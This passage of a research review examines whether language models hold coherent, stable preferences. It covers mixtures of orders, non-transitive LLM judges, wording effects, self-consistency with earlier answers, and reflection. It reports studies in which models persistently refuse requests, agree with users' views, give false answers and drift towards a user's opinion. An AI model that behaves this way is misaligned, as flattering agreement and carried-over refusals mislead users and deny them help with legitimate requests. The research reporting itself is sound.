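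Averaging can also hide a mixture if one order is more common than the others. Suppose the model follows ABC 60% of the time and each of the other two orders 20% of the time. It then picks A over B in 80% of sessions, B over C in 80% and A over C in 60%. With enough sessions, the majority choices form the order ABC, with no cycle, although 40% of the answers came from a different order. The mixture still shows in the proportions, because strong stochastic transitivity requires the model to pick A over C at least 80% of the time, and it does so only 60% of the time.

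### Testing for more than one order

*Multiple latent orderings* used this kind of shortfall to test for a mixture in seven open models. In each of four tasks, every model compared all possible pairs of 50 items. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people should be sacrificed in a runaway-car dilemma, which of two American cities had the larger population, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The researchers varied the wording, presented each pair in both orders and labelled the options with random letters.

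The researchers scored each item by its average win rate against all the others. They then fitted a curve that turned the gap between two scores into a probability of winning, requiring only that a larger gap never meant a lower probability and that equal scores meant a 50% chance. This curve is the null model, which represents one order with the same kind of noise on every item. They used it to simulate 1,000 sets of answers, each with as many comparisons as the real data, to measure how far chance alone would make the proportions fall short of strong stochastic transitivity. In the example with 80%, 80% and 60%, the shortfall is 20 percentage points.

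The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones for every combination of model and task, even when the researchers analysed each wording and presentation order separately. The paper's text reports p < 0.01 for all of these comparisons, but the note to its detailed results reports only p ≤ 0.05, with most at 0.001, the lowest value the simulations could produce.

The size of the effect varied much more than its significance. The average shortfall exceeded chance by only 0.02 percentage points when Qwen 3.6 35B compared cities, but by about 9 points when OLMo 3 7B chose whom to sacrifice.

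A single order could also fail this test if some items were noisier than others. In the Thurstonian model, where each item has its own variance, an item with a higher mean can win less reliably against a third item. But that model cannot produce a cycle among majorities, because the item with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. The researchers found such cycles. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. Unequal noise may therefore explain some of the shortfalls, but it does not explain this cycle.

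To see whether several orders would do better, the researchers fitted this formula:

P(i over j) = Σ π(k) × [ α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) × σ(θ(i,k) − θ(j,k)) ]

In the formula, each answer uses order k with probability π(k). With probability α(k), the model then picks either item with equal odds. Otherwise it tends to choose the item with the higher score θ in that order, and σ, the two-option version of softmax, converts the gap between the scores into a probability. The formula allowed up to five orders. The researchers summarised the result as an effective number of orders, which is 2 if the model uses two orders equally and about 1.4 if it uses one of the two 90% of the time.

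The effective number of orders was between 1.11 and 4.89 in 20 of the 28 combinations of model and task. It was 1.00 in the other eight, so a mixture of orders does not explain the violations there. One of the eight was OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, where the model's average shortfall still exceeded chance by almost 8 percentage points. Its noise may have been unequal or correlated across comparisons, or the model may have compared different pairs on different grounds. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot separate correlated noise from a true mixture.

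The researchers also left out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the answers to those pairs from the rest. The mixture matched or beat the single-order formulas in most cases. It improved on them most for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and little or not at all for cities and jokes. But five of the seven models had more than one fitted order for jokes, so finding several orders did not guarantee better predictions.

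The fitted orders need not represent different values. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, two of the orders ranked Denver as the third-largest of the 50 cities, while the most common one ranked it 41st. Denver has only one population, so this mixture reflects confusion about a fact. For the moral dilemmas, the researchers suggest that a model may have absorbed conflicting values from the many people who wrote its training text and rated its answers, but they did not test this explanation. If it is right, more sessions would give a more accurate estimate of the proportions of the mixture but would not make the model settle on one order.

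### Repeated judgments of the same texts

Noise and position bias seem to matter more in a study of models as judges. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare answers that 20 models, including GPT-4-Turbo, had written to the same instructions. Each judge compared every pair of answers four times, twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the results.

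GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive for 4.0% of instructions when the three models that wrote the answers differed greatly in quality, and for 8.5% when they were similar in quality. These figures include inconsistent ties, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C. When the researchers did not count near-even results as ties, the figures fell to 0.25% and 2.9%.

Position bias caused most of the inconsistency. When GPT-4-Turbo judged the three similar models, it gave non-transitive verdicts on 68 instructions. On 67 of those, swapping the order of the answers in at least one pair changed which answer it favoured. Averaging over both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitive verdicts by 17% to 44% compared with placing the answers in a random order.

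The same correction slightly increased non-transitivity for GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose position bias affected at least one comparison in more than 96% of instructions. If a judge always picks the first answer, averaging over both orders gives an even split. This removes the bias but reveals no preference, and the researchers could count the many resulting near-ties as inconsistent.

Xu and colleagues also combined the verdicts across all instructions to rank the 20 models. With four calls per comparison, they found no cycles in this ranking. With one randomly chosen call, they found a cycle in which Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi 34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5 72B. A finer measure takes three models at a time and compares each pair's win rate with the rate predicted from the other two pairs. The average inconsistency on this measure was about a quarter lower with four calls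 (4.00 × 10⁻⁴) than with one (5.38 × 10⁻⁴).

The researchers took the single calls from the same stored results as the sets of four, so the gain in coherence came entirely from how they combined the judge's answers. The comparison does not separate the effect of swapping positions from the effect of calling the judge twice, but the second call probably added little because they set the temperature to zero.

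### Stable answers that depend on the wording

Repeated sessions show only how a model responds to one particular prompt. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) gave four models a 42-item questionnaire about well-being, adapted from one that psychologists use with people. The models rated statements about themselves, covering subjects such as autonomy and purpose in life, from 1 to 7, so total scores could range from 42 to 294. They rated each statement in a fresh session with no record of their other answers. The researchers ran the whole questionnaire 20 times in each wording at a temperature of 0.7.

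They then made changes that should not have affected the answers. In one version, the model had to put its reply in a block of code. In another, it first rated a fictional conversation for publication in a newspaper. In a third, they told it to assume that it disliked cats.

| Tagliabue and Dung: mean total score | Original wording (standard deviation) | Code block | Conversation first | Dislike of cats |
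|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 178 (5) | 204 | 199 | 195 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 170 (4) | 191 | 202 | 198 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 210 (7) | 213 | 253 | 236 |
| Hermes 3 70B | 161 (9) | 165 | 167 | 155 |

The totals varied little between runs with the same wording, but changing the wording shifted them by as much as 43 points, more than six times the standard deviation for that model in the original wording. A researcher who used only the original wording could have run it thousands of times and obtained a very precise average without discovering the other results.

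The answers were also consistent within each wording. Half of the statements were reversed, so agreement meant lower well-being, and the models rarely contradicted themselves by agreeing with both kinds. Tagliabue and Dung suggest that a model may have several consistent patterns of answers and that small changes in the prompt switch it from one to another. This resembles a mixture of orders, except that the pattern depends on the prompt rather than on chance. Averaging over sessions that all use the same wording therefore cannot reveal the switching.

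The individual answers may have been less repeatable than the small variation in the totals suggests, because random errors partly cancel when 42 ratings are added. If the errors were independent, a standard deviation of 4 to 9 points in the total would correspond to about 0.6 to 1.4 points per item, which is considerable on a seven-point scale. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about preference orders, because it collected ratings of well-being rather than choices between options.

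Tagliabue and Dung also asked three of the models what they would most like to talk about, 100 times with each wording. One version added "if you could select anything" and another "if given complete freedom". Switching from the first wording to the second barely changed how often Claude Sonnet 4 mentioned consciousness (from 80 times to 79), but it halved how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned AI (from 78 times to 39).

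These stated interests predicted some later choices. The researchers let the models move among four virtual rooms of letters, including one room whose letters matched the model's stated interests. Claude Opus 4 took 42% of its letters from that room and Claude Sonnet 4 took 55%, compared with the 25% expected from an even split. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 26%. When the other rooms paid more virtual coins, the shares fell to 33%, 25% and 19%, respectively. The models could read a record of their earlier actions, so the choices in this part of the study were not isolated.

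### Letting models decline to choose

The options a researcher allows can matter as much as the wording. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in two ways. For stated preferences, the models compared the values directly in pairs. For what the researchers call revealed preferences, the models chose between actions that each favoured certain values, in 3,000 hypothetical written dilemmas.

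When the models had to pick an option in both parts, the match between the two rankings varied greatly across models. Mahajan and colleagues then allowed "equal preference" and "depends" as answers to the direct comparisons, and ranked the values using only the pairs where the model still chose a side. The match improved substantially, with the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B rising from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Many of the forced answers apparently reflected weak preferences or none, and leaving them out produced a ranking that better predicted the choices in the dilemmas.

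When the dilemmas also allowed the same answers, the correlation instead fell to near zero or below for many models. Some of them declined to take a side in almost every dilemma, which left few choices for building a ranking. The low correlations may therefore reflect a lack of data more than a conflict between what the models said and what they chose.

The researchers set the models to always give their most probable answer, so repeating the questions would have produced nearly identical results. Depending on the permitted answers, a researcher could have obtained a correlation of 0.2 or 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B and closely reproduced either number by asking again.

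Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by starting a new session with each model's own ranking of the values in the prompt, before the dilemmas. A few models then followed their rankings more closely, but many, including all the Claude models, followed them less closely.

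## How a model's earlier choices shape its later ones in the same session

Mahajan and colleagues had to put each model's ranking into the prompt, but in a continuing session the model's earlier answers are already in its context. A model can therefore become consistent with those answers even if it had no preference when the session began.

### How one answer affects the next

Suppose a model has no preference between a novel and a film, and names each half the time in fresh sessions. Suppose also that each earlier choice in the context adds 2 to the chosen option's logit. If the model happens to choose the novel first, softmax at temperature 1 gives an 88% chance that it will choose the novel again. After two such choices, the chance is 98%. If it happens to choose the film first, it comes to favor the film just as strongly. The model soon seems to have a clear preference within each session,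 even though it still chooses the two options equally often across many sessions.

The 2 points are invented, but an effect in this direction is plausible. In the text that models learn from, someone who says she prefers novels usually keeps saying so, so the most likely continuation is the same answer.

A model that only repeats its answers to the same questions will also repeat any cycle among those answers. To become transitive, it has to use its earlier answers when it compares new pairs. It might infer from "A over B" and "B over C" that it should now say "A over C", or it might notice that it has always taken the safer option and continue that pattern. It could do either without having had the preference before the session.

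### A first answer that the model can or cannot see

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, measured the effect of a single earlier answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, which of two latitudes was correct for a city, then sent a second prompt that let it change its answer. They left the first answer visible in half of the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the rest. The second prompt also described a fictional adviser model with a stated accuracy, which agreed, disagreed or gave no answer. Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions.

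A hidden answer cannot influence the second one. Nobody could arrange the same comparison with people, who would remember what they had said.

Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. Much of this difference comes from cases where the adviser disagreed, in which the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. With no advice, Gemma never changed a visible answer. The reported averages imply that it changed about 12% of hidden ones, and it did so more often when it had been less confident at first. Close decisions are therefore the most likely to change if the model can't see its earlier answer.

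The researchers measured confidence from the logits of the two answers. Seeing its first answer raised the model's confidence in that answer by 21 percentage points on average. The visible answer contained no new evidence about the city, since the model had produced it from the same question and the same weights. When the answer was hidden and the model received no advice, its confidence almost exactly matched the level justified by a calculation from its initial confidence. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also changed their first answers less often when they could see them.

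One possible explanation is that the model copies its previous answer without rereading the question. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked the model which of two numbers was even, a task on which it makes essentially no mistakes, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time and its own answer 8.8% of the time, so it was rereading the question. But this test may reveal little about preferences between nearly equal options, where neither choice is an obvious error.

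Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the model kept its visible answers because it relied more on its context than on knowledge stored in its weights. They invented 400 cities, listed their latitudes in the prompt, and asked about those cities instead. Even with all the relevant information in its context, the model changed visible answers less often than hidden ones (17.2% against 33.2%).

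In a further control, the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from another language model of similar size. The effect disappeared. Gemma gave a different answer 33.2% of the time when the first answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, not a significant difference. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency rather than a pull towards any answer in the context.

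The control shows that the model treats an answer differently when it appears to be its own, but the data don't establish that a drive causes this. People tend to stand by their own claims and disagree more freely with other people's, and a model trained on text of their conversations could reproduce both habits. Under either explanation, an answer the model first gave by chance can make it more likely to give the same answer later.

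### Essays that change a rating

Longer passages of a model's own writing can have a similar effect. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) adapted an experiment in which psychologists get people to write an essay against their own opinion and then measure whether the opinion has changed. GPT-4o wrote a positive or negative essay about Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution. It then answered four questions about Putin's leadership on a seven-point scale. The prompt described the questions as an unrelated task and instructed the model to disregard the essay and use its broad knowledge of Putin.

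In the first study of 150 sessions, ratings were 2.16 standard deviations higher after a positive essay than after a control essay, and 1.80 lower after a negative one. Psychologists call this measure Cohen's d and usually regard 0.8 as large.

The second study had 900 sessions, 150 in each of six conditions. In half of the sessions, the prompt told GPT-4o that it could freely choose which essay to write but that one kind would be more useful. In the other half, the prompt instructed the model to write a particular essay. The averages below are on a common scale with a mean of zero, and d compares each essay with the control essay in the same column.

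| Lehr and colleagues: rating of Putin | Instructed | "Free" choice |
|---|---|---|
| After a positive essay | 0.85 (d = 2.01) | 1.24 (d = 2.75) |
| After a control essay | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| After a negative essay | −0.91 (d = 1.37) | −1.08 (d = 1.83) |

People's opinions typically change little when they are ordered to write an essay, but GPT-4o's ratings changed greatly even when it was ordered to. For both positive and negative essays, its ratings differed from those after the control essays by about three-quarters as much when it was ordered to write as when it was given a choice.

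Lehr and colleagues accept that an ordinary "context window effect" may explain this part of the result, because a favourable essay makes further favourable text more likely. They argue that this explanation does not predict the additional change under choice, which they attribute to something that functions like a human sense of self. To check whether GPT-4o had written better essays when given a choice, they had Claude 3.5 rate 600 essays for quality and for how positive they were about Putin. Adjusting for these ratings did not noticeably reduce the effect.

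The evidence that choice mattered was uneven. Comparing the two columns gives a d of 0.98 for positive essays but 0.25 for negative ones, and the smaller difference was not significant on the numerical ratings alone. Lehr and colleagues explain that the choice wording slightly raised ratings in general, which added to the effect of positive essays and hid part of the effect of negative ones. After they adjusted for this, choice strengthened the effect of both kinds of essay.

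Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that the context cannot be a rival explanation, because every part of a prompt, including the words "freely choose", affects the model through the context. Small changes in wording can have large and unintuitive effects, so a difference between two prompts is weak evidence of a self. They also found that positive and negative essays moved GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who had written them. Lehr and colleagues answered in *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025) that their new data invalidated this evidence, and that they had never claimed the model was sentient.

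The difference between essays and single-letter answers may explain why the finding about authorship seems to contradict the control in which Gemma ignored another model's answer. An essay contains reasons and claims about Putin that can affect a later rating whoever wrote them, whereas a letter such as "b" gives almost no information about a city except that someone chose it. The essays' effect may therefore come mostly from positive text leading to more positive text, while the effect of a bare record of choices could depend more on the model recognising the choices as its own.

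The essay experiment shows that a model's stated preferences can become consistent in opposite directions in different sessions. GPT-4o's ratings tended to agree with the essay from the same session. Although the model's weights were the same in every session, ratings in sessions with positive essays ended more than three standard deviations away from those in sessions with negative essays.

Attitude change does not appear in every setup. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) used language models to simulate people in classic psychology experiments. Some simulated participants followed reasoning steps based on a theory, such as the theory that people change their attitudes to relieve the discomfort of contradicting themselves. A minimal version without these steps showed no attitude change in any condition. These models were playing characters, which may explain why the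 result differs from GPT-4o's, but it still suggests that a model won't always adjust its opinions to match what it has just done.

### Habits over a conversation

A small effect from one answer to the next can build up over many turns. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) studied three behaviours: refusing a request, agreeing with the user's stated view, and giving false answers. For each combination of model and dataset, they generated 100 conversations of 20 turns and recorded whether each of the model's answers showed the behaviour.

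Their measure adds two probabilities: the chance that the behaviour appears again right after an answer that showed it, and the chance that it stays absent after an answer without it. If a model refused 40% of requests regardless of what came before, the sum would be 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. A sum above 1 means that neighbouring answers tend to be alike.

The average across three open models and six datasets was 1.31. The two refusal datasets had the highest values, 1.57 and 1.59. On the dataset with 1.59, the models refused 89% of the time after a refusal and 30% after an answer. The corresponding figures for false answers to general-knowledge questions were 44% and 32%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed broadly similar patterns.

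Some of this persistence may come from the questions, because Simhi and colleagues arranged each conversation so that neighbouring questions were similar in meaning. A model might refuse two similar requests about weapons even in separate sessions. When the researchers shuffled the questions, the carryover weakened, which they attribute to the loss of a coherent topic. But shuffling would also weaken the pattern if each answer depended only on its own question. A cleaner test would be to ask the model the same question after different earlier exchanges.

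The researchers also examined the models' internal activity, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. Behaviours that persisted more tended to have more clearly separated internal states (correlation 0.78). The researchers describe the model as trapped in part of its internal space, but a correlation cannot show that the separation causes the persistence.

If topic matters, earlier choices should affect later ones more in a long series about similar lotteries than in a series that jumps between lotteries, films and public policies. This would fit Mazeika and colleagues' finding that long passages about software engineering hardly changed a model's preferences.

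In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) varied the history while keeping the question the same. In one example, the model acts as Alex, who has received 30 euros by mistake and can return all, half or none of it. Before the question, the prompt describes something good, bad or neutral that Alex did, unrelated to the money. The researchers combined 120 sets of three such histories with 120 decisions, giving 1,080 cases. They read the probability of each option directly and rotated the labels so that a preference for one label would not affect the results.

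Researchers found that histories of earlier behaviour systematically changed the models' choices, depending on how good or bad that behaviour was. They also extracted a pattern of internal activity that distinguished good histories from neutral ones. Adding or subtracting this pattern while the model processed a neutral history changed its later choices in opposite directions, and by more than the prompts had.

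These histories describe a character's deeds, not choices the model made itself, but they show that past conduct in the context can matter even when it is irrelevant to the present decision. A model might also act against its past conduct, a possibility that the example of the novel and the film leaves out. Psychologists have found that people sometimes behave worse after a good deed, as if it had earned them permission, and sometimes behave better to make up for a bad one. La Cava and Tagarelli designed their measures to detect both reactions as well as consistency. A model that reacted in either way would become less consistent as the session went on.

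### Whether choosing changes what people like

The human counterpart is choice-induced preference change, the idea that people come to like something more because they chose it. In the first experiments, by the psychologist Jack Brehm, people ranked household objects, chose one of two to take home, and ranked all the objects again. In a typical version, people rank 15 objects and choose between the ones they ranked seventh and ninth. On average, the chosen object rises in the second ranking and the rejected one falls. Psychologists call the sum of these two movements the spread, and they long took a positive spread as evidence that choosing had changed people's preferences.

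*On the Mathematics of the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Selinger and Tapp, 2018) explains an objection that Keith Chen and Jane Risen published in 2010. People's rankings contain random errors, so a person's choice gives additional evidence of what they liked all along. A later ranking can therefore move towards the choice without the person changing their mind.

Suppose half of a group truly prefers a toaster to a hairdryer and the other half prefers the hairdryer. Each time anyone ranks or chooses, they follow their true preference 80% of the time. Of the people who rank the toaster higher at first, 68% will rank it higher again. Of those who also choose the toaster between the two rankings, 76% will. The second figure is higher because people who also chose the toaster are more likely to have preferred it from the beginning, not because choosing it strengthened their preference. Brehm compared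 a control group with only those people whose choices matched their first ranking, which creates this same difference.

Chen and Risen corrected the problem by having a control group rank the objects twice before choosing. A later choice cannot affect an earlier ranking, so any spread in this group must come from errors. The group that chose after the first ranking and before the second had only a slightly larger spread, which weakly supported the idea that choosing changes preferences.

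Selinger and Tapp suggest a design that needs no control group. Everyone chooses between the same two objects, which the experimenter picks before seeing any rankings. If nobody changes their mind, the first and last rankings are independent draws from the same distribution, so swapping them leaves the expected spread unchanged. But swapping them also turns every rise into an equal fall and so reverses the sign of the spread, which means the expected spread must be zero.

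The assumption that nobody changes their mind is true of a language model in fresh sessions. If a researcher asked for a ranking, a choice and another ranking in three separate sessions, the choice could not affect the second ranking, but Brehm's analysis could still show an apparent effect. Comparing visible and hidden answers avoids this mistake, because the model produces its first answers in the same way in both conditions, and the conditions differ only in whether it can read those answers later.

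Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, found a way to assign choices to people at random. They used eight target lotteries, such as a 32% chance of £4.70 and a 68% chance of £1.50. In the first stage, one group compared each target with a plainly worse lottery and the other group compared it with a plainly better one, so anyone who preferred more money would choose every target in the first group and reject every target in the second. In the next stage, both groups compared the same targets with new lotteries that were neither plainly better nor plainly worse. One of the 16 choices determined each person's payment.

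People who had chosen the targets earlier went on to choose them 6.05 times out of 8 on average, compared with 6.02 for people who had rejected them (p = 0.37). The researchers designed the experiment to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, a little below the average of 0.26 in earlier psychological studies. The final sample of 586 was somewhat smaller than planned, because they excluded 132 people who had chosen a plainly inferior lottery at least once.

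For simple lotteries, a past choice had almost no effect on people's later choices. But an easy choice between a better and a worse lottery gives people nothing to justify afterwards, and Alós-Ferrer and Granic leave open whether harder choices change preferences. People may also be more easily influenced when they judge paintings or holidays than when they know the exact odds.

### Telling discovery from a followed record

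A model that is nearly indifferent among A, B and C can still give coherent answers within a session by following the record of its earlier ones. Suppose that in each session it compares A with B, then B with C, then A with C. It answers the first two questions at random. If those answers imply an answer to the third, it gives that answer. Otherwise it answers the third at random too.

| First two answers | Third answer | Order | Share of sessions |
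|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C | A over C, from the record | ABC | 25% |
| B over A, C over B | C over A, from the record | CBA | 25% |
| A over B, C over B | Random | ACB or CAB | 12.5% each |
| B over A, B over C | Random | BAC or BCA | 12.5% each |

The choices within every session are transitive. But each option wins half of its comparisons across sessions, so two sessions agree on only half the pairs on average. They produce the same complete order about 19% of the time.

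A short calculation shows why agreement need not rise with coherence. Let p be the share of sessions that end with A preferred to B. Two sessions agree if both prefer A or both prefer B, so the probability of agreement is

p² + (1 − p)² = ½ + 2(p − ½)²

If p is the share of sessions that choose A, two sessions agree 50% of the time when p is one half, 68% when p is 80%, and 100% when every session reaches the same answer. Agreement increases only if p moves away from one half. A model that keeps its first answer throughout a session doesn't change p. If the model is discovering a preference for A, sessions that began with B should switch to A, which raises p and therefore agreement.

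| Three options | Triples without a cycle | Pairs on which two sessions agree |
|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses, no record | 75% | 50% |
| Coin tosses, then following the record | 100% | 50% |
| Complete discovery of one order | 100% | 100% |

Both measures should rise if the model is discovering its preferences. If it is instead following the record of its earlier choices, only within-session coherence should rise, at least for a model that starts out indifferent.

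The distinction is less clear if the model leans one way from the start. Suppose it answers each pair in line with the order ABC 80% of the time in fresh sessions. If it followed its first two answers whenever they implied a third, it would choose A over C in about 90% of sessions, and the chance that two sessions agree on that pair would rise from 68% to 81%. The model would be combining several noisy answers, much as a researcher does by averaging. If it followed the order only 55% of the time, agreement on the pair would rise from 50.5% to 51.1%.

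Researchers can separate the two explanations further by writing the early answers themselves. They could start some sessions with answers that fit the order ABC and others with answers that fit CBA, then ask the full set of questions several times. A model that follows its earlier answers will tend to end with the order they fit, while a model that discovers a stable preference should reach the same order from both starting points. The invented answers would have to appear as the model's own, since Gemma disregarded an answer attributed to another model. They should also concern fairly close choices, because a model may reject an answer that is plainly wrong.

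A comparison group could see the same earlier questions with the answers hidden. If coherence rose there too, the record of choices could not be the cause, and the model might instead be learning from the range of options in the questions.

Agreement between sessions can also be misleading. At a temperature of zero, sessions with identical prompts will agree from the start, so their agreement isn't evidence of learning. The sessions therefore need to differ in both question order and option position. Even then, both measures might rise because the model adopts the same simple rule in every session, such as choosing the option with the highest average payout.

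No published study appears to have given a model a full set of preference questions several times in one session and reported both measures. The closest experiment used choices with a correct answer. In *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B choose repeatedly between pairs of options to earn as much as possible. Every prompt included a complete record of previous outcomes.

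Both models favoured options that had done well relative to their alternatives, even if those options paid less in absolute terms. For example, if one pair pays 20 and 10 points and another pays 40 and 30, a chooser with this bias may later prefer the 20-point option to the 30-point option because 20 was the better result in its pair. Making the comparisons more explicit strengthened the bias, and asking the models to estimate the expected outcomes removed it. The record already contained all the information they needed to rank the options correctly.

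## Feedback, reflection and long conversations

Besides a model's earlier answers, a session can contain reports of how its choices turned out, a user's approval or disagreement, and text in which the model reconsiders an answer. Reports of outcomes might give the model information about what its options are worth. A user's opinions might give it a ranking to follow, whether or not that ranking is coherent. Reconsidering an answer adds no new facts, but it could expose a contradiction. Only the reports of outcomes resemble the feedback that moved people's choices towards expected utility in van de Kuilen and Wakker's lottery experiment.

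### Outcomes and contradictions

The earlier example offered a choice between 3,000 dollars for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, then repeated the question with both chances divided by four. Someone who saw these options played out often enough would learn that the 4,000-dollar gamble pays more on average in both questions. If she then chose it both times, her answers would satisfy the independence axiom. But learning this would take many plays, because a single play of the 80% gamble typically differs from its average by 1,600 dollars. After 64 plays, her estimate of the average would still typically be off by 200 dollars, which is as large as the difference between the gamble's true average and the certain 3,000.

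A model can calculate both averages from the question, so it has less to learn from outcomes than a person does. It also receives only a sentence about the result, whereas a student in the laboratory finds out what it is like to win nothing. But outcomes do add luck to a session. If a model sees the 80% gamble played five times, about a third of sessions will contain five wins and the rest at least one loss. If losses make the model cautious, its choices could become consistent within each session but differ more between sessions.

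A record of outcomes can also bias a model's choices, as it did in Hayes and colleagues' experiment.

A researcher could also show a model a cycle in its own answers and ask it to resolve the conflict. No published experiment seems to have done this with preferences, but theoretical work suggests what to look for. *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (2021) considers someone who must accept a new preference that conflicts with her existing order. She has to give up some of her existing preferences, ideally no more than necessary, and the paper proposes that she decide which by ranking the preferences themselves.

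Suppose that in every session a model chooses a novel over a film, the film over a concert, and the concert over the novel. It can break the cycle by reversing any one answer:

| Answer the model reverses | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| Novel over film | Film, concert, novel |
| Film over concert | Concert, novel, film |
| Concert over novel | Novel, film, concert |

Reversing any one of the three answers produces a coherent order. If the model chooses at random which answer to reverse, every session becomes transitive, but average agreement between sessions falls from 100% to 56%. If it always reverses the same answer, agreement stays at 100%, and the model may hold the other two preferences more firmly. The experiment would therefore need many separate sessions, because any single session would look like a success in either case.

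### Reconsidering an answer

In *Think Again!*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) tested whether extra reasoning makes models' opinions more consistent. They wrote a survey on 20 subjects, such as free speech and surrogacy, with 12 to 38 questions on each. Ten models answered it in three ways: choosing an option directly, writing out their reasoning first, and reconsidering after reading their own reasoning and answer. The researchers asked every question five times in each way and scored answers from −1 (strong support for one side) to 1 (strong support for the other).

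Their reliability score measures repeatability. It is 1 minus half the average difference between two answers to the same question, so four answers of "agree" and one of "neutral" would score 0.9. Their topical consistency score compares answers to different questions on one subject. They averaged the five answers to each question, took the standard deviation of those averages across the subject, and subtracted it from 1.

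| Kour and colleagues | Reliability, direct | Reliability, after reflection | Topical consistency, direct | Topical consistency, after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek 3 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
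| Average of all ten models | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

Compared with answering directly, reflection lowered reliability in nine of the ten models and raised topical consistency in nine of the ten. The models might seem to have become less certain about individual questions but formed a more unified view of each subject.

The topical consistency score is weak evidence for that conclusion because it can easily rise for other reasons. A model that picked one of the five scored answers at random would get about 0.68, which is higher than any of the ten models scored. Averaging five random answers gives a result close to zero for every question, so the answers to different questions appear to agree. The random model's reliability would be only 0.6, so the fall in reliability after reflection could have caused some of the rise in consistency. Milder opinions also raise the score, and the two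 models whose consistency rose most, Llama 3.3 70B and Granite 3.2, gave much milder answers after reflecting. GPT-4 Turbo is a better example of real improvement, because it became more consistent while expressing stronger opinions.

Kour and colleagues call the gains limited and point out that varied answers on one subject may come from a nuanced view. For example, someone can support surrogacy and still think a surrogate should be able to change her mind.

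Reflection rarely changed the models' opinions much. The share of answers that moved by more than 1 point on the scale ranged from almost zero for GPT-4o to 8% for Llama 3.2 3B. The models could see their first answers, and in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, seeing its first answer made Gemma less likely to change its mind. They also reconsidered each question without seeing their answers to the others, so they had little chance of finding contradictions between answers. However, reasoning before answering raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4 on the ladder test, so the effect of reasoning may depend on the task.

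A model's final answer can even contradict its reasoning. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-4B, a small model, prompted with what the paper calls a heroin persona. Asked to choose between 14 dollars today and 280 dollars in 19 days, the model wrote that it would prefer the 14 dollars, gave a reason, and answered "LATER". In another question, it chose 47 dollars today over a later payment of 924 dollars, but chose to wait when the later payment was 925. There has to be a switching point somewhere, but the model's reasoning was almost word for word the same on both sides of it, so the reasoning cannot explain the switch. These are single cases from one small model playing a role, but they show that a model can write more reflection without that reflection determining its choice.

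### When a user disagrees

In Jiang, Guo and colleagues' *Beyond One-Way Influence*, 266 people gave their opinion on one of 50 controversial topics. Two groups then argued for at least ten minutes with a chatbot instructed to oppose them, while a control group read a statement of the opposing view. In one of the chatbot groups, the chatbot also had information about the person's background and general opinions.

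People's opinions hardly changed. The chatbot's position moved substantially towards the person's, and moved further when the chatbot had personal information about the person. Both sides were most likely to change position in exchanges where the person told a story from their own life. The chatbot started from an assigned position, so part of its movement may be a return to what it would have said without instructions, but that cannot easily explain why personal information increased the effect.

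A user who pushes back can make a model's answers more coherent if the user's own preferences are coherent and the model adopts them. This is similar to a model staying consistent with its own earlier answers, except that here it follows what the user has said.

Users can sway a model only so far. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) studied ten-turn conversations about conflicts between two values. Half of the scenarios set self-direction against security, and the other half set universalism, or concern for everyone's welfare, against power. One model played a user who argued for one of the two values, and the researchers tracked three assistant models: Qwen3 14B and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

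They measured values with a probe, a formula that estimates from a model's internal activity which values a text expresses. They had trained it on texts that already carried value labels. At each turn t, they subtracted one value's score from the other's:

A(t) = z(a, t) − z(b, t)

Here z(a, t) and z(b, t) are the scores for the two values, in standard deviations. A positive number means value a is stronger.

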